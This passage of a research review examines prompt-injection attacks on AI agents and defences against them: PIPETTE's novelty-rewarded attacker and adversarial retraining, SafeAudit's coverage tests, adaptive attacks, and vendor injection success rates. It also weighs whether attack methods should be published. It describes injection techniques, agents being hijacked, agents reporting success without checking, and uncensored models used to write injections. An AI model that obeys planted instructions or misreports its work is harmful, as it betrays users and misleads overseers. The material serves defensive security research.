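The test used 40 AgentDojo task pairs and three attacks that were absent from the training. One is a fixed set of injections, and the other two, TAP and GENETIC, are searches that revise an injection up to about 250 times. The table counts the pairs on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent:

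| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four set-ups, but only the first gap is wider than two tasks. Even for that gap, a sign test would give a p-value between 0.008 and 0.20, depending on how many hijacked tasks the two agents had in common. The experiment is good evidence that breaking twice as many tasks does not guarantee better protection, but only weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training material than RL-Hammer's.

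He and colleagues picked the 40 pairs because fixed attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates should not be read as estimates for AgentDojo as a whole.

### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE's own attacker earns a bonus for techniques that its earlier successes do not explain:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains in general terms how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as the lemonade.
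2. The software converts the explanations into lists of numbers and finds 32 building blocks, a few of which can be added together to approximate any one explanation. He and colleagues call this set a dictionary.
3. When a new injection succeeds, the software picks the blocks that best approximate its explanation. A second model grades, from 1 to 5, how fully those blocks account for the injection.
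4. The grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score ES, and the bonus is success × (1 − ES), where success is 1 or 0.
5. At regular intervals, the software rebuilds the dictionary to include the latest techniques, which then stop earning the bonus.

If a lemonade injection only rewords the claim that the task is finished, it should get a grade of 5 and no bonus. One that adds something new to that claim might get a 3 and half the bonus. A failed injection earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker has no reason to produce gibberish.

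PIPETTE's attacks succeeded on 70.54% of the training pairs with Qwen3-4B, about as many as PISmith's. Yet after reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, the agent was vulnerable on eight of the 40 test pairs, compared with 19 after training on PISmith's. The other three set-ups also improved, with one vulnerable pair left after imitation training of Qwen3-4B, two after imitation training of Llama, and four after reinforcement learning with Llama.

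The bonus may not fully explain PIPETTE's results. PIPETTE worked on 12 task pairs in each training step and the other methods on four, so over 250 steps it returned to each pair about five times on average, compared with about twice for the others. It also collected the most injections. Running PIPETTE's search without the bonus would separate these causes, but the paper tests individual parts only in the retraining stage.

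He and colleagues also measured how well each collection's dictionary explained the fixed set of unseen attacks. With Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE; with Llama, it was about 0.35 for RL-Hammer and 0.77 for PIPETTE. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell as its collection grew. A growing collection cannot lose a technique, so the fall probably comes from the dictionary, which common techniques can dominate. The score also depends on the grading model, whose grades He and colleagues have not checked against human ones.

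### Keeping the agent useful

He and colleagues also counted how many of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Training attacks and method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| RL-Hammer, imitation | 49.5% | 15.5% |
| PISmith, imitation | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE, imitation | 58.8% | 29.9% |
| RL-Hammer, reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 29.9% |
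| PISmith, reinforcement learning | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| PIPETTE, reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 35.1% |
| PIPETTE, with its own training method | 64.9% | 41.2% |

After imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, Llama completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. Its low hijack counts may therefore partly reflect a reduced ability to carry out tasks, whether the user's or the attacker's.

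PIPETTE's own training method has two additions. The agent learns to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether every planned call serves the user's goal. It also gets feedback on individual words. During training, the developer knows which text was planted, so the software can compare how likely the model would have been to write each word if told to ignore that text and if told to obey it:

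word score = log P(word | told to ignore) − log P(word | told to obey).

If the picnic agent writes "lemonade", and the two probabilities are 2% and 50%, the score is ln(0.02/0.50), or −3.2. If it writes "forecast", with probabilities of 60% and 30%, the score is ln(0.60/0.30), or +0.7. Training therefore discourages "lemonade" and encourages "forecast", whereas a single reward for the whole run does not identify which step was the mistake.

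The next table shows how many of the 40 pairs GENETIC, the stronger of the two searches, broke before and after the full treatment. The middle column gives an earlier trained defence for the same model:

| Model | No added defence | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 5 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | – | 4 |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to prioritize the developer's and user's instructions over text from tools, but GENETIC still succeeded on all but three pairs. After the full treatment, the two larger models each completed only one fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks. But when GENETIC attacked Qwen3.6-27B, the share of user tasks completed fell from 97.5% to 90.0%.

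With only 40 pairs, each hijack changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. TAP never broke the hardened Llama agent, but zero out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of about 7% on similar tasks. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. AgentDyn also shares tools and some attack goals with AgentDojo, so the test tasks were more familiar to the agents than tasks from an unrelated benchmark would be. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining, which cannot reveal weaknesses that the retraining creates.

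### Situations that existing tests leave out

PIPETTE evaluates a collection of attacks by the techniques in it. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's tools and looks for dangerous situations that safety benchmarks have missed. In its tests, the user is honest but sometimes vague, and the harm comes from a mistake in a chain of tool calls rather than from an attacker.

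The SafeAudit system has a language model list realistic chains of calls for a given set of tools and work out how each could go wrong. The picnic agent might search the calendar, get the weather and update an entry. It could find two picnics and silently pick one, use a forecast from before the user changed the date, or report success without checking that the entry had changed. SafeAudit then turns each pattern into concrete tests with different users, including some who have told the agent not to ask for confirmation.

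Nobody can list every possible failure, so coverage cannot be a percentage of the whole. Chen and colleagues instead measure how much the lessons of an existing benchmark would prevent:

1. For each benchmark test, a language model writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe action, such as "ask which entry the user means if a search finds several".
2. An algorithm picks a small set of rules that together prevent the benchmark's unsafe cases, and a person removes duplicates.
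3. The tester runs the agent on SafeAudit's new tests, adding the rules to its system prompt one at a time, and drops each test once a judge model rates the run as safe.
4. The share of new tests still unsafe after the last rule is the uncovered rate.

On this view, two findings are duplicates if the same rule prevents both, even if their wording and tool calls differ. Counting findings this way gives the number of repairs needed, which is close to what a developer needs to know.

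Chen and colleagues audited 12 environments from three benchmarks, with 500 new tests for each. For comparison, they also asked a model directly for unsafe situations and adapted the test generator from SIRAJ. These are the average uncovered rates over the 12 environments:

| Source of the new tests | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to a model | 22.8% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
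| SIRAJ, adapted | 30.0% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| SafeAudit | 45.4% | 29.9% | 19.0% |

SafeAudit's rates in individual environments ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%. SIRAJ had the higher rate in five of the 36 comparisons, although the paper describes SafeAudit as consistently ahead. In one case SafeAudit found, the user asks the agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent answers the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded email.

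The uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark, because the method counts a case as a gap in the benchmark when a weak model breaks a rule it was given. In five environments from one benchmark, the rate was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. It also depends on the judge. Switching to GPT-4.1 lowered SafeAudit's rate in the email environment from 56.4% to 45.8%, though SafeAudit still had a higher rate than the direct request in all four environments checked.

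Chen and colleagues also took the first 10, 20 and so on up to 100 tests from a pool and found that the uncovered rate rose before levelling off. They interpret this as growing coverage, but the rate is a proportion, so its expected value would be the same at every size if the pool were randomly ordered. The rise suggests that the later tests were harder to prevent, which doesn't show that the larger sets covered more of the possible failures.

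### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Developers usually know the standard attacks, or similar ones, when they build a defence, but a real attacker can study the finished defence before choosing what to try. The title of *The Attacker Moves Second*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, refers to this problem. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human ingenuity to get past 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections, according to a study of pop-ups by Zhang and colleagues. Most visual defences in the pop-up study also failed.

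In *PIPETTE*'s tests, GENETIC succeeded far more often than fixed attacks. Against Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD as the defence, five fixed attacks succeeded in an average of 0.52% of cases, while GENETIC broke 30% of its 40 pairs. For Meta-SecAlign on Llama, the figures were 0.81% and 12.5%. On the InjecAgent benchmark, fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5-nano, which OpenAI trained to resist injections, but *PISmith* reports a 95% success rate for its trained attacker.

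Part of such a gap comes from the number of tries. If every try had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 248 tries would succeed on 71% of tasks without any adaptation. The 40 pairs were also chosen for their vulnerability. To isolate the benefit of adapting, a tester would need to compare the search with 248 different injections written in advance and tried on the same tasks.

"Adaptive" can also mean two things, which He and colleagues distinguish. The attacker may know how the defence works, or may revise the attack after each failure. Their searches revised the attacks, but used standard instructions with no information about PIPETTE. PIPETTE has not yet been tested against the harder kind of attacker, who would know that the agent checks tool results for instructions and could look for text that passes this check.

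### Results for current models

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The conditions can matter more than the model. These are Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, as VentureBeat reported them:

| Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
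| Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |

Repeated attacks can succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The shortfall suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some cases but keep failing almost indefinitely in others.

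Newer Claude models do much better. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attackers' success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the deployed product may be harder to attack than the model alone.

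Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests, and in at least some settings it is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its limits. Resistance to injections, refusal of harmful requests and care in ordinary work are separate qualities, and a model can improve in one while getting worse in another.

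OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an attacker model that it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August update. When a user tried to override higher-priority instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks. When the attacks came through a tool, they succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI measured these rates in its own test environments.

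According to OpenAI, the later GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests to agents, such as requests to help commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and does better on prompts from human red-teamers. In most of these tests, the attacker is the user, so they do not show how much the model's resistance to injections has changed.

Gray Swan's 2.0% and OpenAI's 3.77% are not comparable because the attacks, tasks and number of attempts all differ. These rates also don't separate attacks in images from attacks in text, which matters because an agent that uses a graphical interface reads screenshots. They provide no evidence about altered recordings.

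### Publishing attack methods

The strongest reason to publish attacks is that other researchers can check and use them. Because the code for RL-Hammer and PISmith was public, He and colleagues could test whether the two methods' attacks make good training material. AgentVigil's code was not yet public, so Zhang and colleagues had to test VeriGrey against an imitation of it. A developer who receives the actual injections can also reproduce the failure, repair the agent and confirm that the repair works.

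The instructions given to the attacker affect red-teaming results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 attacks on five open models, varying only the instructions and keeping the attacker model and search method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. They conclude that interpreting a red-teaming result requires knowing the instructions the attacker was given.

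The case against publishing attacks is that attackers can copy them. An injection that relies on a general technique may work on many tasks and, like the pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues tested, on other models. Attackers can use a published method immediately, but retraining a model takes time, and people who run an open model on their own machines may never install the new version. Attackers can also use the same tools as researchers. For their searches, He and colleagues used public versions of Qwen models that had been modified not to refuse, because the ordinary versions often declined to write injections.

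Researchers differ widely in how much of their red-teaming material they publish. In a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues found some that release full prompts, some that withhold them to prevent misuse, as *Rainbow Teaming* did, and some that mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Chen and colleagues have released SafeAudit's code with examples, which is fairly low-risk because its tests involve honest users. In the PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues print their prompts only in part and promise to release the code on publication.

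Researchers can also publish only part of the information. Feffer and colleagues ask them to at least describe the instructions along 13 dimensions, such as their length, whether they contain examples and how they define harm. That would help readers interpret a success rate without giving them a working attack, but it would not be enough to reproduce the result. Researchers can also send the attack privately to the developer to fix, as the AudioHijack team did with Microsoft and Mistral AI. Private reports work less well when the same technique affects dozens of agents whose developers the researchers do not know.
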